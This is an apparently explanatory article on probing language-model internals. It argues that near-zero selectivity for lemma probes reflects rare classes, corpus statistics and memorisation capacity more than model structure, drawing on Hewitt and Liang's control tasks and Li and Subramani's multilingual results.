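# Why probes for word identity show near-zero selectivity: rare classes, sparse labels and memorisation

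## Probes, lemmas and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal states to find out which properties of a text those states carry. If a probe can predict from the model's state at a word whether the word is a noun, the state must contain information that correlates with being a noun. But a probe with enough weights can also memorise which words go with which labels, and its accuracy then reflects its own capacity at least as much as anything about the model.

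To check for this, researchers train the same probe again on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. They call the difference selectivity. It is usually well above zero for grammatical properties such as tense or number. For a word's dictionary form, however, Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found it close to zero at every layer of the models they probed, even where accuracy was high. This could mean that the models represent each word as a separate item, with no link to related words. It could also result from the way selectivity is measured.

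### What a probe takes in and puts out

A language model splits its input into pieces, mostly words and fragments of words, and gives each piece a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer of the model then updates these vectors, mixing in information from the surrounding text. To train a probe, a researcher picks a layer and pairs each word's vector at that layer with the word's correct label from an annotated corpus. When a word spans several pieces, Li and Subramani use the vector of the last one.

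The probe receives only that vector, so it has information about the word's spelling and neighbouring words only to the extent that the model has encoded it there. The probe outputs a score for each class, or possible label, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Training changes the probe's weights and leaves the model's fixed.

Two designs matter here. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, so each class score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Stack m training vectors of length d into a matrix X, and write their labels as a matrix Y with one column per class, which holds a 1 where an example belongs to the class and a 0 elsewhere. Li and Subramani then compute the weights in a single step:

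W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). Each class has its own column of d weights in W.

The other design is a network with one hidden layer. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets any negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get the class scores. Li and Subramani use 64 hidden units. The zeroing step lets the network respond to two features that occur together while ignoring each of them alone, which no weighted sum can do.

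*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, gives the usual interpretation of the two probes: a linear probe tests whether a property is linearly accessible in the vector, and a network probe tests whether a more flexible mapping can retrieve it. Neither probe shows that the model uses the property in its later layers.

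### Tokens, word forms, lemmas and inflection

"Word" can mean several things, and the statistics below depend on which meaning is used. A token is one occurrence of a word in a text. (Engineers also use "token" for the pieces into which a model splits its input, but here it always means an occurrence of a word.) A word form is a distinct spelling, such as "walked", however often it occurs. A lemma is the dictionary form that stands for a set of word forms. In James Joyce's *Ulysses*, the word form "houses" has 26 tokens, while the lemma "house", which also includes the forms "house" and "housed", has 198 (Corral, Boleda and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2015, *Zipf's Law for Word Frequencies*).

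Inflection is the grammatical category that a word form expresses, such as plural or past tense. It cuts across lemmas, as Li and Subramani illustrate with walk, walked, jump and jumped. Anyone sorting these four word forms by lemma puts walk with walked and jump with jumped. Sorting by inflection puts walked with jumped. A probe can attempt either sorting from the same vectors, and Li and Subramani trained probes for both. (They write "lexeme" for what is here a lemma.)

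Inflection has a small set of categories, whereas a lemma probe needs a class for every lemma in its corpus. Corral and colleagues counted 29,450 word forms and 12,469 lemmas in *Ulysses*. About 70% of those lemmas (8,670) appear in only one form, so the novel contains no second form that a probe could group with the first. The share is somewhat lower in *Vanhempieni romaani*, a novel in Finnish, which is heavily inflected. It has 35,931 word forms and 13,510 lemmas, and about 58% of the lemmas (7,837) appear in only one form.

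Lemma prediction also depends much less on context than some other tasks do. A part-of-speech tagger needs context to tell whether "walk" is a noun or a verb, but the lemma is "walk" either way. A word's spelling usually determines its lemma, though there are exceptions such as "saw", whose lemma can be "see" or "saw".

### How a control task works

The random-label comparison comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If a model's vectors lose no information about the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, and high accuracy is then weak evidence of what the model has organised. Hewitt and Liang therefore built a companion task, which they called a control task, that only the probe could be responsible for learning.

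1. List the vocabulary V, that is, every distinct word form v in the corpus.
2. For each v, draw a label C(v) at random from the label set of the real task, independently of all other word forms.
3. Give every token of v the label C(v), in the training text and the test text alike, whatever sentence it stands in.
4. Train a probe of the same design on the same vectors with these labels, and measure its accuracy on the test text.
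5. Subtract: selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Because the labels in the second step are random, knowledge of grammar or meaning doesn't help. The third step still makes the task learnable. A probe can do well by identifying the word form from the vector and outputting the label that went with that form in training, which is what "memorising" means here. Earlier experiments on overfitting had given each example its own random label, but Hewitt and Liang wanted a task with a strong structure unrelated to language.

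Applied to lemmas, the procedure might give the four example words these labels:

| Word form | Inflection | Lemma | Control label for the lemma task (one possible draw) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| walk | base form | walk | house |
| walked | past tense | walk | jump |
| jump | base form | jump | walk |
| jumped | past tense | jump | house |

In the lemma column, "walk" and "walked" share a label, so training examples of one can help a probe with the other. In the control column, they don't share a label. "Walk" and "jumped" share a control label in this draw, but only by chance, so the probe has to learn each word separately.

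Hewitt and Liang themselves worked with part-of-speech tagging, where the label set has 45 tags. They drew the control labels in proportion to how often each tag occurs, so that a common tag in the real task stayed common in the control, though they thought the exact distribution unimportant. The vectors came from the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the text from the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus of English. These are their results for four probes, in per cent:

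| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network differ by only a tenth of a point in accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, but the network is more than twenty points ahead on the control task because it is much better at storing an arbitrary label for each word form. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers its accuracy by a tenth of a point on part-of-speech tagging and by twelve points on the control task.

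Hewitt and Liang took low selectivity as a warning about the probe. The more easily a probe can answer correctly without relying on the linguistic properties of the vectors, the less its accuracy has to reflect those properties. They concluded that probes with the usual settings had far more capacity than they needed, and that the network's small gain in accuracy might come from the excess. They did not conclude that ELMo lacks information about parts of speech, and their figures would rule out that inference, because the same vectors and labels gave a selectivity of 26.0 with one probe and 4.5 with another.

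They also examined the probes' errors. The network probe often tagged singular proper nouns ending in -s as plural, such as "Systems" in a company name, and the linear probe did this much less. They guessed that the network detects signs of plurality and signs of being a proper noun separately, then combines them into a distinction that the vectors do not encode. This is only a hypothesis from reading through errors by hand, but it illustrates their concern about unselective probes.

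Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers bears more directly on lemmas. A linear probe on ELMo's second contextual layer was slightly less accurate at part-of-speech tagging than one on the first (96.6 against 97.2) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that word identity is easier to read off the first layer, where a probe can use it as a shortcut to the tag. Subtracting the control score is a sensible way to discount word identity in part-of-speech tagging, where it is a nuisance, but in lemma prediction word identity is very nearly what the researcher is asking about.

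The measure is still in use. Barez and colleagues recommend that every probing study report a control-task baseline, but say only that low selectivity leaves open whether the probe exploited spurious features or real structure. They describe the control as assigning random labels to inputs, and do not mention the original requirement that all tokens of a word form share a label. If each token got a fresh random label instead, the probe could memorise nothing that carried over to the test text, control accuracy would drop to chance, and almost any task that a probe can learn would look selective. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training, restates the common view that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control, and adds that a negative result is weak evidence of absence.

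*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity during a model's training and shows how much it depends on the set-up. Some of its tasks ask for statistics of short word sequences, and the test sequences never occur in the training set. The control probe therefore can't use memorised labels, and it scores below zero on R², where always guessing the average scores about zero. Subtracting this negative score makes selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. On two tasks about the position of words in a sentence's grammatical structure, selectivity is negative throughout training, because the true labels depend on context and are harder to decode than control labels fixed to each word form.

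### Why most words are rare

Hewitt and Liang had 39,832 training sentences for 45 tags, or nearly 900 sentences' worth of words per tag. No lemma task has close to that much data per class, because word frequencies fall quickly with rank. If the words of a text are ranked from most to least frequent, a word's frequency is roughly a constant divided by its rank, f = C/r. This is Zipf's law, named after George Kingsley Zipf, who popularised it, although Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf's law revisited*, credit Estoup with reporting it earlier. In the Brown corpus of American English texts, "the" occurs about 70,000 times and "of", the second most frequent word, about 36,000 times (Yang, 2009). According to *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech*, 0.3% of English word forms account for half of all tokens.

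Nobody has a settled explanation for Zipf's law. Some researchers have argued that it follows from building words out of letters, so random typing would produce it too, but Corral and colleagues note that simple versions of random typing do not match the exponents found in real language. *Unzipping Zipf's law* (Lestrade, 2017) traces the skew to grammar and meaning working together. Sentences need articles about as regularly as they need nouns, but a language has only a handful of articles and many thousands of nouns, so each article has to occur very often. Within a word class, words with more general meanings fit more situations and so occur more often. In Lestrade's computer model, neither factor produced a Zipfian distribution without the other.

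Grouping word forms into lemmas does not remove the skew. Corral and colleagues tested ten novels in four languages and found that Zipf's law held for lemmas as well as word forms, at least among the more frequent ones. In their analysis of *Ulysses*, a book of about 269,000 tokens, only 1,024 of the 12,469 lemmas occur 26 times or more. For each of the other 92%, a probe's training and test examples would have to come from 25 occurrences or fewer.

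The rarest lemmas occur only once. If the single token falls in the test text, the probe has no training example of that class. In the ridge formula, the column of Y for that class is then all zeros, so its column in W is too, and its score is zero for every input. If the token falls in the training text instead, the weights for that class come from one vector, including whatever was peculiar to that sentence, and the test text has no token to check them against. A lemma with two tokens can have at best one in each text.

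The control task has a similar problem. A probe can predict the random label of a word form that never occurred in training only by chance, which puts a ceiling on control accuracy, as Hewitt and Liang noted. But the control task assigns labels by word form, while the real task assigns them by lemma. If "housed" appears only in the test text, a lemma probe may still label it correctly from what it learned on "house" and "houses", while the control probe can only guess.

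## How much selectivity a lemma task allows

Once a control probe has memorised every label available to it, a lemma probe can do better only on new forms of familiar lemmas, such as "housed" after training on "house" and "houses". The share of these forms in the test text therefore limits selectivity, and that share is small in an ordinary random split.

### The ceiling

Suppose the training text contains "walk" and "jumped" but no form of "swim". Every token in the test text then belongs to one of three groups:

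- known forms, which also occur in the training text ("walk"); call their share of the test tokens a
- new forms of known lemmas, where the training text has another form of the lemma but not this one ("walked"); call their share b
- new lemmas, of which the training text has no form at all ("swims"); call their share c

On the control task, a probe that memorises every training label gets all the known forms right and, as Hewitt and Liang noted, can only guess the rest. If thousands of lemmas are equally likely as labels, guessing adds almost nothing, so control accuracy is at most about a.

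On the lemma task, the same perfect memory also gets the known forms right, provided that each form has only one lemma. If the probe has in addition learned to link every form to its lemma without error, it gets the new forms of known lemmas right too. It still fails on new lemmas. Its accuracy is a + b, and its selectivity is

(a + b) − a = b.

This is the selectivity ceiling. Take a test text of 100 tokens, of which 88 are known forms, 6 are new forms of known lemmas and 6 belong to new lemmas:

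| Group | Tokens | Correct on lemma task | Correct on control task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known forms | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| New forms of known lemmas | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| New lemmas | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 94 | 88 |

The selectivity is 6 points, although this probe generalises perfectly and makes no avoidable mistakes. A probe that only memorised the 88 known forms would score 88 on both tasks and have a selectivity of 0. Perfect generalisation therefore raises selectivity by just 6 points. A researcher who saw only the totals of 94 and 88 might well call the selectivity near zero and attribute the high accuracy to memorisation.

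The ceiling depends on the corpus and the split, and no improvement in the language model can raise it. More training text doesn't help either, at least in the long run: as the training text grows, it takes in more of the forms that occur in the test text, which turns new forms into known ones and pushes b towards zero. (A researcher can raise b on purpose by keeping chosen word forms out of training, as a later section describes.)

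### How selectivity gets above the ceiling

Real probes do not memorise the control task perfectly, and this changes the result a good deal. Write L for accuracy on the lemma task and K for accuracy on the control task, each measured within one group. Overall selectivity is then the sum of the differences, weighted by the size of each group:

S = a(Lₐ − Kₐ) + b(L_b − K_b) + c(L_c − K_c)

Control accuracy on new forms is about zero, and so is lemma accuracy on new lemmas. This leaves

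S ≈ a(Lₐ − Kₐ) + b·L_b

The ceiling comes from setting Lₐ, Kₐ and L_b all to 1. If the control labels are harder for the probe to store than the lemmas, Kₐ falls below Lₐ, and that gap has the largest weight in the formula. With the same shares of 88, 6 and 6, a weaker probe might get 95% of the known forms right on the lemma task, 80% of them right on the control task, and only half of the new forms of known lemmas. Its selectivity would be 0.88 × 0.15 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.162, nearly three times that of the perfect probe, even though it generalises half as well.

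Even when every word form has appeared in training, lemmas can be easier for a probe to store than random labels. If the vectors of "house" and "houses" are similar, one set of weights can serve both, and every example of one form strengthens the probe's answer for the other. On the control task the two forms usually have different labels, so the probe has to rely on whatever distinguishes their vectors. A gap between the two tasks on known forms can therefore reflect a real relation between the forms of a lemma, but its size also depends on how much the probe can store.

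The gap can also be negative. A form such as "saw" has two possible lemmas but only one control label, so a probe that ignores context will make errors on the lemma task that it doesn't make on the control task.

Published totals are enough to show how much of a selectivity figure comes from word forms seen in training. A probe that fully memorised the control task would score at least as high on it as any real probe has, and lemma accuracy can't exceed 1. The ceiling on its selectivity is therefore at most 1 minus the highest control accuracy anyone has obtained on the same split. Among the part-of-speech probes that Hewitt and Liang report, a network with two hidden layers had the highest control accuracy, 94.1%, so the ceiling is 5.9 points or lower. Their linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 points, and at least 20 of those must come from word forms seen in training.

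Li and Subramani's results for Turkish show this even more clearly. They probed a Turkish model from Goldfish, a family of small language models each trained on a single language. On the vectors from its first layer, the linear probe reached a lemma accuracy of 0.978 with a selectivity of −0.002, which means a control accuracy of 0.980 and a ceiling of at most 0.02. The network probe's lemma accuracy on the same vectors was only 0.601, but its selectivity was higher, at 0.175, because its control accuracy fell to 0.426. Ranking the two probes by selectivity alone would therefore favour the one that is much less accurate on lemmas.

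At the last layer of GPT-2 Small, an English model from 2019, the network probe found the right lemma for only 7.5% of the test words, and its selectivity was 0.061. That selectivity is higher than the same kind of probe achieved at any layer of Goldfish's English model, where lemma accuracy ranged from 65.6% to 95.2%.

### Six languages

In the text of their paper, Li and Subramani report near-zero lemma selectivity in every language, but the results in the appendix tables are less uniform. (They presented a later version of the paper at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.) The tables cover six languages, using treebanks (corpora with grammatical annotation) of very different sizes. The figures below come from those tables. The selectivities are for a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B, a multilingual model, three quarters of the way through its layers. The upper limit on the ceiling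 is 1 minus the highest control accuracy among the models and probes for that language.

| Language | Tokens | Lemmas | Forms per lemma | Ceiling is at most | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 44,166 | 11,184 | 1.00 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| German | 84,710 | 24,140 | 1.32 | 0.068 | 0.113 |
| English | 54,816 | 7,848 | 1.49 | 0.018 | 0.131 |
| French | 115,847 | 13,804 | 1.77 | 0.037 | 0.139 |
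| Russian | 193,320 | 20,943 | 2.86 | 0.097 | 0.222 |
| Turkish | 20,881 | 3,776 | 3.09 | 0.020 | −0.010 |

Chinese is the easiest case to interpret. Its treebank has 11,237 word forms for 11,184 lemmas, so lemma and form are nearly always the same. The lemma task therefore amounts to an arbitrary labelling of word forms, which is how the control task is defined.

If every lemma had exactly one form, the lemma task would be mathematically equivalent to a control task made by randomly reshuffling the labels. Reshuffling changes only the order of the columns in the label matrix Y of the ridge formula, and hence the order of the columns in W. The scores would be reordered in the same way, so accuracy would not change and selectivity would be exactly zero, whatever the vectors contained. Hewitt and Liang drew each label independently, which is not quite a reshuffle because some forms end up sharing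 a label, but the linear results are very close to this prediction. Across the models and layers, lemma accuracy in Chinese runs from 0.67 to 0.98, while selectivity stays within about 0.003 of zero. These zeros aren't evidence that the models fail to relate the forms of a lemma, because almost every Chinese lemma in the data has only one form.

The network probe departs slightly from this on Goldfish's Chinese model, where its selectivity falls as low as −0.064, meaning it predicted the random labels more accurately than the lemmas. One possible reason is that if each of the 11,237 forms is assigned one of 11,184 labels uniformly at random, about 37% of the labels are never used, so the network has fewer classes to tell apart. But the same probe's selectivity stays within 0.012 of zero on the Qwen models, so this can't be the whole explanation.

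In the next four languages, selectivity rises with the number of forms per lemma, from German to Russian. This fits the account of known forms above. When lemmas have more forms, their labels differ more from an arbitrary labelling, and a probe can gain more from similar vectors. Selectivity depends on the variety of forms in the corpus, which can be quite different from the variety in the language. German, for example, has richer inflection than English but lower selectivity, because it has fewer forms per lemma in the treebank (1.32 against 1.49). A likely reason is that German writes compounds as single words, and each compound counts as a separate lemma that seldom appears in a second form.

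Four languages are not much evidence for a trend, and their order doesn't hold in every model. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, selectivity peaks slightly higher in English (0.146) than in French (0.137). The treebanks also differ in size and in the kinds of text they contain.

The ceiling does not predict how the languages rank in selectivity. For English it is at most 0.018, about as low as for Chinese, yet the selectivity is 0.131, so known forms must contribute at least 0.113. They contribute at least 0.045 in German, 0.102 in French and 0.125 in Russian. Most of the lemma selectivity in English, French and Russian therefore arises because the linear probe stores the lemmas of known forms more easily than random labels for them, not because it can handle forms it has never seen.

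Turkish does not fit the pattern. It has the most forms per lemma, but Qwen2.5-7B's selectivity on Turkish never gets above 0.014. Two features of the data probably explain this.

The tested words can't be an ordinary sample of the treebank. With 20,881 tokens and 11,680 word forms, at least 2,479 forms must occur only once, because the other 9,201 would fill the remaining 18,402 tokens if they occurred exactly twice each. These single occurrences make up 12% of the corpus, and any that were in the test text would be forms the probe hadn't seen in training. Control accuracy could then hardly exceed 0.88 in a random split, but it reached 0.980. Li and Subramani say they set aside 20% of each corpus for testing, which would be about 4,176 Turkish words, but their counts of tested words by inflection add up to only 1,439. They seem to have left out many rare words, although they don't mention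 this when describing the split, and the remaining words may not have close to three forms per lemma.

The other is treebank size. Turkish has the smallest treebank by far, so the probe has fewer random labels to store. At the depth shown in the table, control accuracy is 0.849 in Turkish and 0.576 in Russian. If the probe can store the control labels about as easily as the lemmas, known forms add nothing to selectivity, and the low ceiling limits it. Selectivity reappears where storage is harder. At the last layer of Goldfish's Turkish model, lemma accuracy drops to 0.614 and selectivity rises to 0.144. Small negative values such as −0.010 mean little, because with about 1,400 test words, an accuracy of 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.009.

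In Russian, overall accuracy and selectivity don't show whether the probe generalises to new word forms. The highest control accuracy is 0.903, so known forms make up at least 90.3% of the tested words. The highest lemma accuracy is 0.960. If known forms make up only 90.3%, new forms make up the other 9.7%, and the probe must have correctly labelled at least 5.7 of those 9.7 percentage points, which would be impressive generalisation. If known forms make up 96% or more, it need not have labelled any new forms correctly. Reporting accuracy separately for known and new forms would show how well the probe generalises.

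### The embedding layer

With a linear probe, lemma selectivity in German, French and Russian is lowest at the start of the network for every model that Li and Subramani tested. In English, the start is often also where lemma accuracy is highest. For the English model Pythia-6.9B, the linear probe has an accuracy of 0.980 there and a selectivity of −0.002. If selectivity measured the model's lexical structure, this would be puzzling, because the layer from which a probe recovers lemmas best would have none.

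The embedding layer is a lookup table with one vector for each piece of text in the model's vocabulary. The surrounding words don't affect the vector yet, so a word that forms a single piece gives the probe practically the same vector every time it occurs. A probe that has learned the right answer for "walk" from one training sentence will repeat it for every "walk" in the test text, and this works as well for a random label as for a lemma. In the formula, Lₐ and Kₐ are then both close to 1, so known forms contribute nothing and selectivity can't rise above the ceiling.

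Pythia's control accuracy at this layer is 0.982, so the table's ceiling for English is at most 0.018. Even a probe that linked every new form to its lemma would have had a selectivity below 0.02. The measured selectivity of −0.002 is therefore almost no evidence about whether Pythia's embeddings of "walk" and "walked" are related. It may be negative because of ambiguous forms, since the vector for "saw" is the same whichever lemma is correct.

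In later layers, a word's vector changes with its sentence, which makes both tasks harder, especially the control task. Between the first and last layers of Pythia, the network probe's accuracy falls from 0.976 to 0.655 on lemmas and from 0.981 to 0.542 on the control task, so selectivity rises from −0.005 to 0.113. The probe gets worse at naming lemmas at every step, so the rise in selectivity doesn't show that Pythia builds up lexical structure. Hewitt and Liang found the same combination of lower accuracy and higher selectivity when they compared ELMo's layers.

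Selectivity can also be near zero at the embedding layer when accuracy is low. Qwen2.5 splits many Russian words into pieces, and the probe receives only the last piece, which may be an ending that hundreds of words share. Lemma accuracy in Russian is 0.315 for all four Qwen models, although the smaller and larger models have embeddings with different lengths and values. This suggests that the probes can use only the identity of the last piece, which is the same in all four. Losing the rest of the word harms the lemma and control tasks about equally, so selectivity is about 0.01. A quarter of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, the model has mixed in information from the earlier pieces, and lemma accuracy is 0.960 and selectivity 0.165.

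So selectivity rises after the embedding layer in both models, but accuracy rises with it in Qwen's Russian and falls in Pythia's English. Li and Subramani report that Pythia's tokeniser splits 39% of the English words, yet the probe recalls the random labels of 98% of the tested forms. This remains unexplained, but either the last piece of a word is nearly always distinctive, or the vectors they extracted at this depth already contain information from the earlier pieces.

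Li and Subramani treat inflection as the property that models represent systematically, but its selectivity at the same layer is also near zero. On Pythia's embeddings, the network probe predicts inflection with an accuracy of 0.940 and a selectivity of −0.025, and the linear probe's selectivity is 0.017. If near-zero selectivity meant that a model had merely memorised a property, Pythia would have merely memorised inflection too, at least in its embeddings. By the last layer, the linear probe's selectivity is 0.484 for inflection and 0.141 for lemmas, a difference that depends largely on how many classes each task has.

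## Why random labels become easier with more classes

Slightly more than half of that difference at Pythia's last layer, 0.181 out of 0.343, arises because the linear probe predicts inflections more accurately than lemmas. The other 0.162 comes from the control tasks, where the probe memorises random lemma labels with an accuracy of 0.631 and random inflection labels with only 0.469. Subtracting control accuracy therefore lowers selectivity more for lemmas.

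The tables that Li and Subramani publish imply these control accuracies for a linear probe on BERT-Base, an early English model whose vectors have 768 entries:

| Depth in the network | Control accuracy, 8 inflection labels | Control accuracy, 7,848 lemma labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding layer | 0.586 | 0.764 |
| One quarter | 0.485 | 0.641 |
| Half | 0.421 | 0.531 |
| Three quarters | 0.370 | 0.450 |
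| Last layer | 0.342 | 0.406 |

The probe scores higher with 7,848 random labels than with eight at every depth, whereas guessing would produce the opposite result. If all labels are equally likely, a guess among eight is right one time in eight, and a guess among 7,848 is almost never right. The English tables cover 20 models at five depths, and the lemma control is easier in 97 of those 100 cases. The exceptions are the last layer of DeBERTa-v3-Large and the embedding layers of two versions of Llama-3-8B.

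The two tasks may not have used the same test words. Li and Subramani's error tables list 9,832 test items for inflection and 3,057 for lemmas. If the smaller number counts tokens rather than distinct lemmas, the lemma test may have contained more of the frequent words, which are easier to memorise. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the two controls are almost equal in Llama's embeddings (0.871 for inflection, 0.867 for lemmas). If the lemma test words were much easier to memorise, they should have been easier there too.

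### One or two forms per label

A linear probe has one column of weights per class. For vectors with 768 entries, that makes 6,144 weights for the eight inflection classes and about 6 million for the 7,848 lemmas. With more classes, each column also has fewer word forms to distinguish from the rest. The English corpus has 11,720 word forms, so if eight random labels are equally likely, each label is assigned to about 1,465 forms that have nothing in common. A single column of 768 weights must produce high scores for all of these and low scores for the other 10,255. With 7,848 labels, each label has one and a half forms on average, so a column typically has to distinguish only one or two.

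A simplified probe gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose that each of n word forms has one fixed vector of length 1 pointing in a random direction, and that the probe adds up the vectors of all the forms in a class and uses the sum as that class's weights. A form then scores 1 on its own class from its own vector, plus whatever its vector happens to have in common with the others in the sum. For two random vectors with d entries, this overlap is as often negative as positive, and its typical size is 1/√d. With K classes there are about n/K overlaps in each sum, and together they add noise of a typical size of

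√(n / (K·d)).

With 768 entries and eight labels, the noise is about 1.38, which is larger than the signal of 1, and the probe would get about 30% of the forms right. With 7,848 labels, the noise is 0.044. Even the highest of the 7,847 wrong scores would typically be about 0.17, so the probe would almost never make a mistake. Adding classes creates more wrong scores that could exceed the correct one, but it also reduces the noise in each score, which lowers the risk of error by much more than the extra scores raise it.

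Real probes can do better or worse than this. With eight labels, ridge regression does better because it partly corrects for overlaps and fits frequent forms best, as they contribute more training examples. But in a real model, a form's vector varies from sentence to sentence, and some test forms never occur in training. Both problems lower control accuracy for any number of labels. BERT-Base's results are therefore much closer together than 30% and 100%, but they differ in the same direction.

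### What a flat boundary can separate

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 makes part of this argument exact. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out the problem. Take p points in N dimensions. There are 2ᵖ ways to divide them into two groups. In how many of these can a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in N dimensions, separate the two groups perfectly? If the hyperplane passes through the origin, the answer is

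C(p, N) = 2 · [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ].

A hyperplane can split a set of points into two groups in every possible way when there are no more points than dimensions, and in half of the possible ways when there are exactly twice as many points as dimensions. Beyond that, if the number of dimensions is large, the share of splits it can make quickly drops to almost zero.

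A probe's score for each label is a weighted sum, and the probe ranks label A above label B when A's score minus B's is positive. That difference is also a weighted sum, so the boundary between A and B is a hyperplane. If a probe has memorised every control label, then for every pair of labels, a hyperplane must separate the forms with one label from the forms with the other.

Two of the eight inflection labels cover about 2,930 forms between them, and the labels are assigned to forms at random. In 768 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate half of the possible two-way divisions of 1,536 forms, but fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ of the divisions of 2,930. A linear probe on 768-dimensional vectors therefore has no realistic chance of memorising eight random labels for the whole vocabulary. Llama-3-8B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, more than the 2,930 forms, so a hyperplane can always separate the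 two labels. A perfect control score also requires the same eight columns of weights to work for all 28 pairs of labels at once. With 7,848 labels, two labels cover about three forms, which a hyperplane can separate at either vector length.

Separating one lemma label from all the others is easier than the theorem suggests for 11,720 forms in 768 dimensions. The theorem counts all divisions equally, and nearly all of them put about half the points on each side. A division with a single form on one side is very unusual and far easier. Vectors of equal length lie on a sphere, and a flat cut can slice any single point off a sphere. This works even in two dimensions, where a straight line can cut any single point off a circle, however many other points there are.

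The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which Orhan defines as any N or fewer of them being linearly independent. Real embeddings break this assumption. Llama's tokeniser splits about 36% of the English words, and at the embedding layer, two words that end in the same piece give the probe the same vector. No boundary can separate them in any number of dimensions. This probably explains why Llama's control accuracy at this layer stops at about 0.87 for both tasks, and why the network probe does no better (0.870 for inflection and 0.864 for lemmas).

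*Curse of dimensionality*, a 37steps article on pattern recognition, raises another objection: Cover's reasoning treats all labellings as equally probable. The article calls the reasoning almost useless for the field because this is never true in practice. The criticism is fair where labels have real structure, but a control task's labels are random by design. If all labels are equally likely, a form that can have either label A or label B is as likely to have one as the other, as the theorem requires. The theorem can't predict a control accuracy such as 0.586, because it only counts perfect separations of the training points.

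### Longer vectors lower the selectivity of inflection

In the simplified probe, noise shrinks as vectors get longer. Lengthening them from 768 to 4,096 entries raises accuracy on eight random labels from about 30% to about 61%. With 7,848 labels, accuracy was already close to perfect at 768 entries, so longer vectors should help the inflection control more than the lemma control.

At the embedding layer, the linear probe predicts inflection about equally well from BERT-Base (0.934) and Llama-3-8B (0.912). But its selectivity is 0.348 for BERT-Base and only 0.041 for Llama, because control accuracy is 0.586 for BERT-Base and 0.871 for Llama. Anyone who looked only at selectivity would conclude that Llama's embeddings contain almost no information about inflection.

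These two models differ in more than the length of their vectors. BERT adds information about a word's position in the sentence to its embeddings, so the same word has slightly different vectors in different positions, and this makes memorising harder. Llama does not. Comparing models within a family avoids most such differences:

| Model | Entries per vector | Inflection control | Lemma control | Inflection selectivity |
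| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Base | 768 | 0.586 | 0.764 | 0.348 |
| BERT-Large | 1,024 | 0.646 | 0.813 | 0.292 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 0.592 | 0.740 | 0.347 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 0.603 | 0.775 | 0.324 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 0.640 | 0.814 | 0.289 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.199 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.059 |

In all three families, inflection selectivity falls as the vectors get longer, while accuracy on the real inflection labels stays within about 0.01. The inflection control clearly gains more than the lemma control, as predicted, only in Qwen2.5, where length increases most. In the BERT and GPT-2 families, both controls rise, and the lemma control rises slightly more in GPT-2. Length isn't the only factor, since OLMo-2-7B has vectors as long as Llama's but its inflection control reaches only 0.769.

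A longer vector also has no effect when it doesn't identify the word, as with the Russian word endings in Qwen2.5's embeddings. The inflection control is 0.332 for the 1.5B model and 0.333 for the 7B model.

A vector's length is only an upper limit on the number of directions a probe can use, and it's not obvious how to measure the real number. Li and Subramani counted how many directions account for 90% of the variation among a layer's vectors. In the middle of the model, the count is 2,051 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1 for Pythia-6.9B, because a few of Pythia's entries take extremely large values. Yet the probe's control accuracy at that depth is higher on Pythia than on Llama, both for inflection (0.558 against 0.492) and for lemmas (0.731 against 0.650), so this count doesn't determine how much a linear probe can memorise. Li and Subramani set the penalty λ to only 0.01, so the probe can put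 large weights on directions with little variation.

Control accuracy also changes during pretraining. Li and Subramani probed OLMo-2-7B at several points in its training and found that lemma accuracy fell over time while selectivity rose, so control accuracy must have fallen even more. They interpret this as a sign that the model gets better at distinguishing linguistic features from control tasks. A simpler interpretation is that the model's vectors come to depend more on context, which lowers control accuracy more than lemma accuracy, as it does in later layers.

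The same issue affects rankings of different models. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used selectivity to compare how well seven models encode parts of speech in six African languages. AfroLM had the highest selectivity in four of them. They say the reason is unknown, but suggest that the way AfroLM selects its training examples may have improved how it encodes syntax. But AfroLM would also have scored highest if its vectors made random labels harder to memorise. Comparing control accuracies between the models would help distinguish these explanations.

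### How the control labels are drawn

The calculations so far assume that every label is equally likely. Hewitt and Liang instead matched their control labels to tag frequencies, and Aduah and Meyer did the same. With 45 tags and a large vocabulary, both methods give every tag many word forms, but they produce quite different tasks when there are thousands of lemmas.

If 11,720 forms each receive one of 7,848 labels with equal probability, the chance that a given label is never used is

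(1 − 1/7,848)¹¹·⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.22,

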